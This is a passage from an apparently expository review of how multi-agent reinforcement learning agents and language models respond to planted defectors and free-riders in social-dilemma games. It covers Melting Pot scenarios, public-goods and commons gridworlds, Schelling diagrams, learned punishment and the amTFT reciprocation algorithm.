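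Of the 44 participants, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though most gave somewhat less than the others' average. Another 13 gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Six had hump-shaped schedules, in which they roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. A test that covered only low contributions by the others would have misclassified these six as conditional cooperators.

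A group's average contribution can hide who is free-riding. Cheung let participants respond to the separate contributions of two other players and found that they gave less when the others contributed unequally, even if the average stayed the same. Participants may therefore respond differently to one complete free-rider among generous contributors than to a group in which everyone gives a little less. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. With three other players and 21 possible contributions each, a full table would need 9,261 entries. Cheung reduced this to ten by using groups of three and only four possible contributions per player.

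An experimenter can fill in such a table for a gridworld policy by freezing the policy and running it at each level in turn. A frozen policy learns nothing between runs, so its behaviour at one level cannot affect its behaviour at the next. Fontana and colleagues did much the same with three older language models. At each level of hostility, each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against a bot that defected at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated when the bot defected in less than 30% of rounds, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the bot always cooperated. A test with only a constant defector could easily have missed this difference.

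If the bot cooperates with probability p, a round of cooperation earns the agent 3p on average, and a round of defection earns it 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Defecting therefore earns p + 1 more points than cooperating, and the difference grows as the bot becomes more cooperative. An agent that maximized only its payoff in the current round would defect whatever the value of p. An agent that cooperates more with more cooperative bots gives up points in the current round, perhaps to reward cooperation or because it expects the bot to respond.

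The average at each level can be misleading if individual runs differ. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) plots a language model's probability of defecting against its opponent's. When the opponent always cooperated, the model followed one of two strategies, defecting either about 20% or about 80% of the time, so an average would describe neither strategy.

Language models also allow experiments closer to Selten's original procedure. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models wrote complete strategies in ordinary language, which the researchers turned into Python programs and entered in tournaments with matches of 1,000 rounds. Each program includes a response even to situations that never arise in play, and an experimenter can read it or run it against any bot. However, it captures only the plan the model wrote, and the same model might play differently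 if it chose each move during the game.

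## Melting Pot and its defectors in two-choice games

Melting Pot puts trained agents among bots they have never met and records how many points the agents earn, so it does not need to classify their moves as retaliation or tolerance. In several of its games, each player in effect chooses between two options, which makes it fairly easy to work out how much a defector lowers the others' scores and what the agents could do about it.

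### The test protocol

A substrate is the map, objects and rules of a game, without its players. Researchers can train agents on it for as long as they like and by any method, provided the agents never train with the test bots. During training, they can also show each agent what its co-players see and earn, but the agent won't have this information in the test. The designers then add a background population of bots to the substrate to make a scenario. During the test, the agents can react to what happens in an episode, but they no longer learn from their rewards.

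The trained agents form the focal population. The tester fills each focal position with a policy drawn at random from this population, independently of the other positions. Leibo and colleagues chose this rule to penalise groups with a fixed division of labour. If one agent always cleans the river and another always eats, the draw may produce a group without a cleaner.

The main score is the focal return. In a game with N positions, let cᵢ be 1 if a focal agent fills position i and 0 if a bot does, and let m be the number of focal agents. Then

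focal return = (1/m) Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ],

where the sum runs over all N positions and E[Rᵢ] is the total reward that the player in position i can expect over an episode. With six focal agents and two bots, the score is the average of the six agents' returns. It is the same whether the bots earn nothing or twice as much as anyone else.

Focal agents outnumber the bots in resident scenarios, which usually test whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor scenarios the bots are the majority, and the focal agents often have to pick up a convention that the bots already follow. The first release also has scenarios with equal numbers of focal agents and bots.

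In universalization mode, the tester draws one policy and fills every position with copies of it, with no bots, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. An agent that relies on others to do the work scores badly because its copies rely on others too. The 2022 scenario lists for the games below do not include this mode.

### Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Arena version of the game, eight players gather the cooperation and defection items described earlier. A player starts an encounter by firing a beam at another player, and the game pays both of them according to what they carry. If v is the share of each kind of item in a player's inventory and A is the payoff table, the player who fired receives

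r = vᵀ A w,

where w is the other player's share of each kind. This is the average payoff if both players picked a random item from their own inventory and played it. Players cannot see each other's inventories, so an agent that wants to predict a partner's move has to watch what the partner collects.

The scenario with two unconditional defectors among six focal agents is in both releases, but the designers' advice changed between them. Leibo and colleagues recommended exclusion, with the agents avoiding the defectors and cooperating with each other. Agapiou and colleagues later recommended retaliation, with the agents defecting against the defectors, and added that agents should probably cooperate until they know who has defected. Avoiding a defector is difficult because an agent can't decline an encounter once the defector is close enough to fire. Either response requires an agent to remember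 who did what, and the first release makes this possible by giving each player a fixed colour for the episode.

The repeated version has two players, and trained agents usually complete more than 50 encounters per episode. Against a constant defector, an agent earns most by defecting from the start, but it begins without information about its partner's strategy. It can watch what its partner gathers or wait for the results of the first few encounters. Agapiou and colleagues add that it should consider whether the partner might be persuaded to cooperate, since the reforming defectors described earlier also begin by defecting.

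Another partner cooperates for a while and then switches to defection. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both cope with the switch, while an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating and loses. In a further scenario, the partner is either a pure cooperator or a pure defector. Always defecting would earn the most against both, but the designers also call grim trigger reasonable, because the bots an agent might try to exploit include reciprocators. The agent's score, however, depends only on the bot it actually meets.

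### Stag Hunt and Boat Race

In Stag Hunt, players choose between hunting a stag, which takes two, and catching a hare, which anyone can do alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner catches hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Player catches hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, a player whose partner hunts stag loses 2 points by switching to hare, so there is no greed motive and the game is not a social dilemma in the strict sense used here. The only reason to catch a hare is fear that the partner will do the same. Hunting stag earns more points on average only if the partner does so more than half the time. The bots that play the defector always catch hares. They do not gain from their partner's loss, but a stag hunter who meets one still gets nothing.

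A lone agent visiting seven hare catchers should therefore catch hares too. When three hare catchers join five focal agents, Agapiou and colleagues want the five to keep cooperating among themselves. If the agents choose partners at random, hunting stag is only slightly better than catching hares. Four of the seven other players hunt stag, so a stag hunter averages 16/7, or about 2.3, points per encounter, compared with a guaranteed 2 for catching hares. If a fourth hare catcher replaced one of the agents, the average would fall to about 1.7, and catching hares would be better. Agents that can recognise and seek out stag hunters can keep cooperating even when there are more hare catchers.

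In Boat Race, players choose partners in a separate stage. Before each of the eight races, the six players have 75 steps to line up with a partner. They then have 225 steps to row to the apples on the other bank. If both players in a boat paddle, it moves one place every three steps. A player can instead flail, which has a 10% chance per step of moving the boat one place, whatever the partner does. Paddling together is therefore more than three times as fast, but a player that paddles while its partner flails loses half a point.

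In the scenario where a lone focal agent has to find the one bot that paddles, the other four flail. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the agent can row the first race with anybody and watch the other boats instead of trying partners in turn, since a flailing player's oar is always up. If the agent could always get the seat it wanted, trying partners in turn would find the paddler in the third race on average and give the agent an average of six races with it. Watching the other boats would raise that average to 7.2, while choosing at random each time would lower it to 1.6.

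Five focal agents racing with one flailing bot cannot exclude it, because one of them has to share its boat. The designers advise that agent to flail as well. The other four can still paddle, so the defector does not have to disrupt cooperation in the rest of the group.

### The 2021 baselines

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established general method; V-MPO, a newer one that did well in single-player games; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. They trained one version of each on the agent's own reward and a prosocial version on the group's average reward. They ran each version once in each game. Each run trained as many agents as the game had players, for a billion steps per agent.

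The table shows average points per agent in Prisoner's Dilemma. The last two columns come from scenarios in which two bots join six focal agents.

| Algorithm | Reward in training | With each other | With two cooperators | With two defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | Own | 7.1 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| A3C | Group average | 20.0 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| OPRE | Own | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| OPRE | Group average | 22.8 | 11.9 | 6.6 |
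| V-MPO | Own | 7.3 | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| V-MPO | Group average | 18.6 | 13.8 | 6.2 |

Among themselves, the prosocial agents earned 2.5 to just over 3 times as much as the self-interested ones. With two defectors present, the prosocial agents' earnings fell by about two-thirds, to slightly less than the self-interested agents earned. The self-interested agents earned about the same with or without the defectors, as one would expect if they were already defecting against each other.

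The scores in Stag Hunt fell even further. The last two columns here show what a single focal agent earned when it visited seven bots.

| Algorithm | Reward in training | With each other | With seven stag hunters | With seven hare catchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | Own | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 |
| A3C | Group average | 26.0 | 20.9 | 6.6 |
| OPRE | Own | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 |
| OPRE | Group average | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 |
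| V-MPO | Own | 26.8 | 29.8 | 20.8 |
| V-MPO | Group average | 25.4 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| Random moves | None | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Leibo and colleagues found the same pattern in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players earn points only if they pick the same composer, but each prefers a different one. Both versions of A3C earned over 10 points in training. When they were placed with seven bots that always picked Bach, the self-interested version earned 8.3 and the prosocial version 1.9. Leibo and colleagues attributed the prosocial agents' low scores to exploitation by defectors, which self-play had not prepared them for.

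### How much of the loss was exploitation

The scores with hare catchers fit this explanation well. An agent could have earned 2 points from every encounter just by catching hares, but the prosocial agents earned little more than an agent moving at random. They had apparently not learned to stop hunting stag when nobody else would join them.

But the prosocial agents also did much worse than the self-interested ones with seven stag hunters, where there was no defector to exploit them. Bach or Stravinsky has no defector in the usual sense either, because an agent can always earn points with a bot that insists on Bach by picking Bach too. All three results fit a broader explanation, which is that the agents had become used to each other and played badly with strangers, including cooperative ones. Leibo and colleagues call the general problem overfitting, and exploitation by defectors is only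 one form of it.

In Prisoner's Dilemma, the scenario with two cooperators serves as a control. The prosocial A3C agents' score fell from 20.0 to 13.7 when two unfamiliar cooperative bots replaced two of their own group, and to 6.3 when the bots were defectors. So nearly half of the fall seen with defectors also occurred with cooperators. The share was about two-thirds for OPRE and about two-fifths for V-MPO. The random draw of focal agents probably did not cause the fall with cooperators, because in universalization mode, with eight copies of one policy, the prosocial agents scored between 18.3 and 21.9, almost as much as in training.

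The defection itself still reduced prosocial agents' earnings, which were 45% to 55% lower with two defectors than with two cooperators. If each agent had met all seven other players equally often and earned nothing from the two defectors, it would have lost only about 29%. The rules of the first release help explain the difference. After an encounter, the player with the lower payoff left the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, while the winner stayed and kept its items. A defector could therefore exploit one agent and go straight on to the next, while its victim was out of the game and could not cooperate with anyone.

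We cannot tell from the focal return whether this happened. Six agents might earn about 6 points each if they kept cooperating and were exploited, or if they responded to the defectors by defecting against everyone. The defectors' returns would help to distinguish these cases, since a defector earns far more from cooperators than from other defectors. Leibo and colleagues analysed the bots' returns but left out resident scenarios because these contain few bots.

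### The different result in 2022

In the second release, prosocial agents again scored lower than self-interested agents across the suite. This time, however, Agapiou and colleagues found that prosocial agents did best in Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest.

The finding is about each game's average over all its scenarios, and only one of the six scenarios in Prisoner's Dilemma Arena contains unconditional defectors. Agents could lose badly in that one and still have the best average if they did well in the others, so the finding doesn't show that the new agents coped better with defectors.

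It is unclear why prosocial agents did well in the others, because they had not in 2021. Apart from the two resident scenarios in the table above, the first release had four Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios with bots, and self-interested agents earned roughly two to six times as much as prosocial agents in all four. In some of these, the agents visited grim reciprocators, with whom the designers thought it best to cooperate until near the end. With bots that overlooked one defection, self-interested A3C earned 52.3 points and prosocial A3C earned 8.7. Half of the Arena scenarios in the second release use grim reciprocators, compared with a third in the first. Judging by the 2021 results, that change alone would have made things worse for prosocial agents.

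The new rules for encounters are a more likely explanation. Under the old rules, self-interested A3C earned 30.9 points when it visited seven unconditional cooperators. At 4 points for each successful defection, it must have had at least about eight encounters. The prosocial version earned 5.7 points, or about two rounds of mutual cooperation. Most of this gap came from the number of encounters, since exploiting a cooperator earned only 1 point more than cooperating with it. A defector used to stay in play while its victim waited. In the second release, both players leave the Arena for 50 steps after an encounter and return with their inventories reset, so the defector has to gather new items before it can defect effectively again.

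Raising the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 5 points should have favoured self-interested agents, but players now start with mixed items, which offsets much of the increase. Under the formula given earlier, when a defector with six defection items out of seven meets a cooperator with six cooperation items out of seven, the defector scores about 4.2 points and the cooperator about 0.6. In the first release, players started with nothing and could collect only one kind of item, so the defector scored 4 and the cooperator 0.

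Agapiou and colleagues also changed the agents. They retuned all three algorithms and gave A3C (renamed ACB) and OPRE a component called PopArt, which keeps learning stable when rewards vary widely in size. They think PopArt explains why ACB rose from last among the three algorithms to first. It is less likely to explain the success of the prosocial versions, because V-MPO already had PopArt in 2021 and its prosocial version did badly in the same scenarios. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 2021 differences, because they were large and similar for all three algorithms. It may still have played a part, since the 2021 scores come from single training runs and the 2022 scores from three.

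An experimenter could separate these causes by running one set of frozen agents under both sets of encounter rules, with the same bots and payoffs. Without that comparison, neither release supports a general claim that training on the group's reward makes agents easy or hard to exploit.

If the 2021 agents failed because they had trained only with each other, training with more varied partners is an obvious remedy. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train a single agent with a pool of teammates and opponents that follow different strategies. The agent stores examples of their behaviour, looks up relevant ones during play, and uses them to adjust the parameters of its policy network. Wang and colleagues report that the agent outperformed earlier methods when playing with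 unfamiliar players in Melting Pot and two other test suites.

That result concerns unfamiliar players in general, and a planted defector is particularly difficult for this method to handle. The method retrieves behaviour that earned teammates high rewards and behaviour that earned opponents low ones, so an agent using it must know which players are teammates and which are opponents. The rules of a team game specify this, but in Prisoner's Dilemma Arena all eight players start on the same terms, and an agent has to work out from their behaviour which two will never cooperate.

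## Free-riders in commons and public-goods gridworlds

A defector in Prisoner's Dilemma takes points from one partner at a time, but a free-rider in Clean Up or Commons Harvest harms all the other players through a shared resource. The damage and the best response both depend on how that resource renews. Melting Pot recommends that agents tolerate free-riders in Clean Up and drive them away in Commons Harvest.

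### Clean Up

In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only while somebody keeps the nearby river clean. In the version Hughes and colleagues describe, new waste appears in one part of the river on about every second step until it covers 40% of the water, at which point apples stop growing. Below that level, the apples' growth rate rises linearly as the waste decreases. Holding the waste steady takes about the same effort at any level, because the group only has to remove new waste, but a cleaner river yields more apples. A group therefore has good reason to clean hard at first and then remove new waste as it appears.

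When three free-riders join four trained agents, Agapiou and colleagues want the trained agents to do all the work of cleaning the river. The free-riders eat part of the crop, but they cannot damage the orchard, because its growth depends only on how clean the river is.

Tolerating the free-riders can still lower the trained agents' score. If two of the trained agents clean throughout while the other two eat alongside the three free-riders, and all five eaters take equal shares, each eater gets 20% of the apples. The four trained agents then average 10% each, half as much as a free-rider. Zapping might improve on this. If one of the two eating agents guarded the orchard and kept all three free-riders out, the other could eat everything, and the average would rise to 25%. But a zapped player returns after 50 steps, so the guard would have to hit somebody about every 17 steps, and a single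 eater might not keep up with the crop. The designers' advice for this scenario does not mention zapping, although it would raise the score if it worked.

Another scenario reverses the roles by placing three trained agents with four bots that spend much of their time cleaning and do not react to free-riding. The designers want the trained agents to eat and never clean, and an agent that cleans lowers its group's score. A high average over all the Clean Up scenarios is therefore a poor measure of willingness to contribute, because the same agent has to clean for free-riders in one scenario and free-ride in another.

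### Commons Harvest

An event with probability p at each step takes 1/p steps on average to occur. With the regrowth probabilities given earlier, an eaten apple therefore takes an average of 40 steps to grow back if at least three apples remain nearby, 200 steps if two remain, and 1,000 steps if one remains.

For example, a patch might have five apples in the shape of a cross, far from any others. Every cell in the cross is within two cells of every other, close enough to count as nearby, so the chance of regrowth depends only on how many apples remain in the patch. The last column shows how many new apples would grow in 1,000 steps if a harvester kept the patch at each number of apples by eating every new one as it appeared.

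| Apples left | Chance per step for each empty cell | Average wait for each empty cell | New apples in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5% | 40 steps | 25 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 40 steps | 50 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 steps | 15 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows | 0 |

The patch produces the most apples when three remain, because the two empty cells both still regrow at the full rate. A free-rider that eats those three apples gains 3 points and ends a supply of about 50 apples per 1,000 steps. If the other agents hold back, they may even leave more for the free-rider to take.

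Compensating for free-riders is therefore much harder than in Clean Up. In Commons Harvest Open, five trained agents meet either the two fighters or the two pacifists described earlier. Agapiou and colleagues recommend that the five harvest with restraint and zap any bot that gets too close to a patch, which they expect to be easier with the pacifists. They give similar advice for Factory of the Commons, in which players turn a limited stock of blue cubes into apples. They suggest shoving a visitor away from the remaining cubes if it uses the machines that consume cubes without replacing them.

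An agent that tolerates every free-rider could do well in Clean Up and badly in Commons Harvest. An agent that chases every free-rider might get the opposite results, since chasing takes time away from cleaning. A good score in either game suggests that the agent responds suitably to that game's free-riders, but gives little reason to expect the same elsewhere.

Apples also regrow at different rates in different versions of Commons Harvest, so results from these versions should be compared with care. An apple with one neighbour takes 1,000 steps on average to regrow in Melting Pot but 200 in the version that Hughes and colleagues used. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced an earlier version in which it takes 100. In the two older versions, a nearly empty patch can recover within an episode, so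 a careless harvester does less lasting damage.

### Rooms that one agent can guard

Commons Harvest Closed puts the apples in two rooms, each with a single entrance. An agent inside can zap anyone who tries to enter. Once it has the room to itself, it can learn to harvest sustainably, much as it would if alone on the map.

In one scenario, two trained agents start inside the rooms, and a larger group of pacifist free-riders starts outside. In another, five trained agents outnumber the pacifists, but only two of the five start inside. Agapiou and colleagues note that this makes defence harder, because the three trained agents outside will probably zap. The two inside have to keep out those three as well as the free-riders.

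The focal return does not measure this inequality. If the two guards earn 100 points each and the other three agents earn nothing, the average is 40, the same as if all five had earned 40. Agapiou and colleagues point out that agents could take turns in the rooms instead, but they have never seen agents learn to do so. Their main score would not reward the more equal outcome.

Perolat and colleagues studied how this kind of exclusion develops. They trained 12 agents together on an open map and gave only one of them a beam, which removed its target for 25 steps. The armed agent learned to hold a small territory and harvest it sustainably. It earned more than the others, which stripped most of the remaining map.

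They then armed all 12 agents and divided the map into walled regions. When each region had one entrance, rewards became much less equal, because the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. If one region also had denser apples, the other agents never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage when the regions had several entrances or no walls.

These experiments had no planted free-riders, and the guards did not need to recognise any. A guard gains by keeping out every agent that eats, even one that harvests carefully, so it would probably treat a cooperative bot in a control episode no better than a free-rider.

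### What trained groups earn

In the second release of Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues found that only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random movement in Clean Up. This result is an average over nine scenarios. Only one of them has bots that never clean, and even agents trained directly on that scenario did no better in it than random movement.

The result for Commons Harvest Open is more informative about free-riders, because both of the game's scenarios include bots that harvest unsustainably. Prosocial agents did best there. They may have driven the bots away, or harvested with more restraint where the bots had not yet been. Counting how often the agents zapped the bots near a patch would help distinguish these explanations.

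In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine social games, most of them from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. They trained agents that shared different amounts of their reward with each other. With a sharing ratio of 0.5, an agent gains half as much from another agent's apple as from its own. In a seven-player game, this means it keeps a quarter of each reward and divides the rest equally among the other six. The table gives the mean returns.

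| Game | No sharing | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |

Sharing a little of the reward raised returns far more in the closed version of Commons Harvest than in the open one. Guo and colleagues think restraint is harder to learn in the open version because nothing divides the space. In Clean Up, full sharing produced only a little over half the return of the best sharing ratio. They suggest this is partly because an agent rewarded for everyone's apples can benefit from the others' work without doing any itself. A group trained to cooperate may therefore already contain free-riders.

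Hughes and colleagues describe a group of five in Clean Up in which two agents consistently did most of the cleaning. If an experimenter replaced one of the other three with a free-rider, the river might stay clean, but replacing one of the two cleaners would stop about half the cleaning. The group could therefore look robust or fragile depending on which agent the experimenter replaced. Melting Pot reduces this problem by drawing agents at random for each episode.

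Guo and colleagues also report that their version of Clean Up trains about 50 to 140 times faster than the original. Experimenters can therefore do more training runs in the same time, which should make it easier to tell whether a response to free-riders is reliable or an accident of one run.

### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of other players who cooperate. For example, in a simplified version of the public goods game that Fischbacher and colleagues used, each of the four players contributes either all 20 tokens or none.

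| Other players who contribute | Player contributes | Player does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Plotted on a graph, the last two columns form two lines. The line for defecting is 12 points higher throughout, so a player always earns more by keeping its tokens. But each player earns 32 if everyone contributes and 20 if nobody does.

The diagram also shows that when one of four contributors becomes a free-rider, the free-rider's earnings rise from 32 to 44, and those of each remaining contributor fall from 32 to 24. If the contributors punished free-riding heavily enough, the line for defecting would drop below the line for cooperating at the right-hand end of the graph, where most of the others cooperate.

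Researchers can't work out the two lines from a gridworld's rules alone, so they train cooperative and selfish policies, freeze them, and run groups with every possible mixture. Guo and colleagues took their cooperators from groups trained on shared reward and their defectors from groups trained on individual reward, then averaged the results over 30 episodes. Each mixture is in effect a small test with planted defectors, although these defectors learned to be selfish rather than following a script.

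In Commons Harvest Open, a single defector severely reduced the other players' returns, usually by taking the last apple in a patch. The cooperators had learned to leave plenty of apples behind, which worked well among themselves but let a defector exploit them. With a defector present, they tended to hold back even more.

In the closed version, the group lost heavily only when there was more than one defector. A lone defector emptied one room and then had to find the entrance to the other. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the map's layout, so a small loss in this game is not evidence that the cooperators defended themselves.

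Both versions of Commons Harvest showed fear without greed: an agent did better by defecting when some of the others defected, but by cooperating when all of them cooperated. By the strict definition used here, both versions are therefore closer to a stag hunt than to a social dilemma. A free-rider in an otherwise cooperative group can thus earn less than a cooperator would, even if nobody punishes it, because it destroys patches it would have eaten from later.

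Agents in Clean Up had a reason to defect out of greed, since an agent earned more by leaving the cleaning to the others once enough of them cooperated. But apples grew only if the group had at least three cooperators. This is consistent with Melting Pot's advice that apples grow fastest when two players clean at the same time, because a cooperator here is an agent with a cooperative policy, and it may spend part of its time eating.

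Like the focal return, a Schelling diagram shows how much a defector costs the cooperators but not how they responded.

### Zapping as competition and as punishment

Agents may zap a free-rider for reasons other than punishment. Perolat and colleagues followed 12 agents, all able to zap each other, as they learned to harvest apples on an open map. At first the agents moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes, they harvested so well that they began to strip the map long before each episode ended, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start. From about episode 1,500, they learned to zap each other, first when apples were scarce and later when there were more. The harvest then recovered to slightly above its original level.

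Perolat and colleagues suggest that zapping gave the apples time to regrow by reducing the number of harvesters. Each hit took one agent out of the game for 25 steps, so fewer were eating at any moment. Zapping a neighbour that harvested sparingly would also have reduced the harvesting, so the agents need not have been punishing overharvesting.

They also drew a Schelling diagram for agents that zapped and agents that did not. By late in training, an agent always earned more by zapping, whatever the others did, because it could eat the apples that its target would have taken. Yet the group as a whole earned most when seven of its members did not zap.

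Hughes and colleagues came closer to studying punishment. Their beam fines the target 50 points and takes 1 point from the agent that fires it, but only if it hits. Some of their agents lost reward when they earned less than others. With the settings that worked best in a group of five, such an agent lost 1.25 points for every point by which another agent's recent earnings exceeded its own. It could reduce this loss by catching up or by fining whoever was ahead.

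In Harvest, a version of Commons Harvest, one such agent among five was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, by fining the agents that took too much. The fines took away a large part of the group's total reward. The agent reacted to the others' earnings, and over a short period the highest earners are often those who overharvest. It might also have fined a bot that happened to find a rich patch and left enough behind, so a test of this agent would need a successful but restrained bot as a control.

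The same penalty did not improve results in Clean Up. Hughes and colleagues explain that a fine can teach an agent to stop doing something, which is all that Harvest requires. In Clean Up, an agent that stops eating still has to discover that it should go to the river and clean.

Agents that lost reward for earning more than others learned to clean, but only when a large share of the group had this penalty. Hughes and colleagues describe these agents as "quite exploitable". A few free-riders could presumably benefit for as long as these agents kept cleaning.

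### Why punishing is itself a public good

An agent that chases a free-rider out of an orchard loses time it could have spent eating. Every agent that uses the orchard benefits from the apples this saves, including those that did no chasing. Punishing free-riders is therefore itself a public good, and agents have a reason to free-ride on it. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem.

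*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses it in a game with ten players. A contributor gives up 1 point to add 3 points to a common pot, which all the players share equally. Defectors contribute nothing. Punishers contribute, and each also gives up 0.35 points per defector to deduct 2 points from that defector. Players can also stay out of the game and receive a fixed 1 point, but suppose for now that all ten take part.

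In an example group of two defectors and eight contributors, the pot holds 24 points, so each player's share is 2.4. The table compares outcomes when no contributor punishes and when one does.

| Player | Nobody punishes | One player punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Contributor that does not punish | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Punisher | (none) | 0.7 |

A single punisher is enough to make defecting worse than contributing. But the punisher earns only half as much as the seven contributors, who get the same protection without punishing anyone. It would earn more if it stopped punishing and one of them took over, but each of them also does better by leaving the punishing to another agent.

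Without defectors, a punisher has no one to punish and earns the same reward as an agent that only contributes, so testers need a defector to tell the two apart. Running several episodes with a planted defector can show whether the same few agents do all the punishing.

Dong and colleagues show that learning agents tend to give up punishing in this game as long as some players defect. Once punishment stops, defecting becomes advantageous again, and players then abandon the failing public good for the fixed payoff. In one variation, punishers also penalise contributors who fail to punish, which can keep cooperation stable if enough players already punish.

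Dong and colleagues propose a different remedy, based on the human tendency to associate with similar people. They encourage agents that behave alike in the rest of the game to behave alike when they reward or punish. Some contributors punish and others don't, so the smaller of these two groups tends to adopt the larger group's behavior. This also makes cooperation stable from some starting points, but if few agents punish at first, they may all stop punishing.

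They add that Hughes and colleagues avoided the second-order problem because their agents lost nothing by punishing, which is almost right. A fine took only 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target, and the punisher's dislike of falling behind gave it a private reason to punish.

Territory offers another way around the problem. An agent that guards a room in Commons Harvest Closed keeps the apples it protects, so it has an incentive to guard them. In the open version, an agent that drives a free-rider from a patch protects apples that its whole group may eat. Agents trained on the group's reward are rewarded for that benefit, while agents trained only on their own reward mostly are not. This may help explain why prosocial agents did best in the open game.

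### Agents that learn what to punish

So far, the punishers have known whom to punish, either because the rules identified the defectors or because they could see who was ahead. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn whom to punish from each other. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, all the agents find out whether it fires. They treat a zap as disapproval and a decision not to fire as approval.

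Each agent uses these examples to train a classifier, a part of its network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent has been doing. In these games, a player's colour changes with its recent behaviour, so an agent can often judge a player it did not see misbehave. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. This eases the second-order problem, because punishing satisfies the motive even when it brings in no apples.

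Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games that require collective action. Groups of these agents free-rode less, coordinated better and earned more. Chance patterns of zapping early in training became shared rules as more agents copied them. The free-riders in these groups were other learning agents, which could change their behaviour after being zapped, so the result shows that enforcement can reduce free-riding among agents that are still learning. A planted bot that never cleans would instead test whether the agents keep punishing a free-rider when punishment has no effect.

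*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) also concerns agents that learn both to obey rules and to enforce them. Its main finding is that silly rules, which forbid something harmless, can help agents learn stable enforcement. One likely reason is that they give agents more practice at punishing. According to Vinitsky and colleagues, researchers in this line of work wrote the classifier that identifies violations by hand, so the agents did not have to work out what was forbidden. Here too, the rule-breakers were learners, not planted violators.

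A group that learns its own rules can also come to punish players that do no harm. Vinitsky and colleagues stress that a norm can be arbitrary, since a group may settle on any of several good ways to cooperate. Melting Pot tests this in Allelopathic Harvest, where berries ripen faster if more of them are the same colour. Two bots join 14 trained agents and plant red or green berries. Agapiou and colleagues say the agents should punish bots that plant the wrong colour for the group. The first hit freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the player for 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

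These bots do their share of the planting, so they are not free-riders. An agent that zaps them may be enforcing a useful convention, but the same habit could lead it to attack a stranger that cooperates in an unfamiliar way. To find out whether a group punishes free-riding or just unfamiliar behavior, an experimenter would need to test it with a bot that contributes in the group's usual way, one that contributes differently and one that does not contribute.

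## Agents trained to answer defection

Researchers have studied agents that come to punish free-riders, and have also designed agents specifically to reciprocate. Most of the agents designed to reciprocate were still learning when they encountered defection. A planted-defector test requires learning to stop before the defector is introduced, and only a few experiments do this.

### How amTFT works

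A gridworld offers no single move for tit-for-tat to copy, so Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) that switches between two complete policies. The switch depends on how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperation.

1. Before the test, one pair of agents trains in self-play on the sum of both players' points, and another pair trains on each player's own points. The first pair supplies a cooperative policy for each player, and the second a selfish one.
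2. The amTFT agent starts the test with its cooperative policy. At each step, it compares its partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place.
3. If the two differ, the agent simulates many copies of the game from that point. In half of them the partner starts with its actual action, and in the other half with the cooperative one. Both players then follow the cooperative policies. The difference in the partner's average reward is its estimated gain from deviating.
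4. The agent adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it runs more simulations to find how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than it has gained.
5. It plays selfishly for that many steps, resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation.

If the total gain is W, the agent needs a number of selfish steps k such that

V(cooperate) − V(selfish for k steps, then cooperate) > αW,

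where V is the reward the partner can expect and α is a constant greater than 1. Raising α makes defection more expensive for the partner, but it also makes a false alarm more expensive. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets the partner keep small gains.

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, a partner gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection that follows (1 instead of 3). One round of mutual defection would only cancel the gain, so with a threshold of zero and α just above 1, the agent has to defect for two rounds. It then cooperates again, whatever its partner did in the meantime, whereas tit-for-tat waits for the partner to cooperate first.

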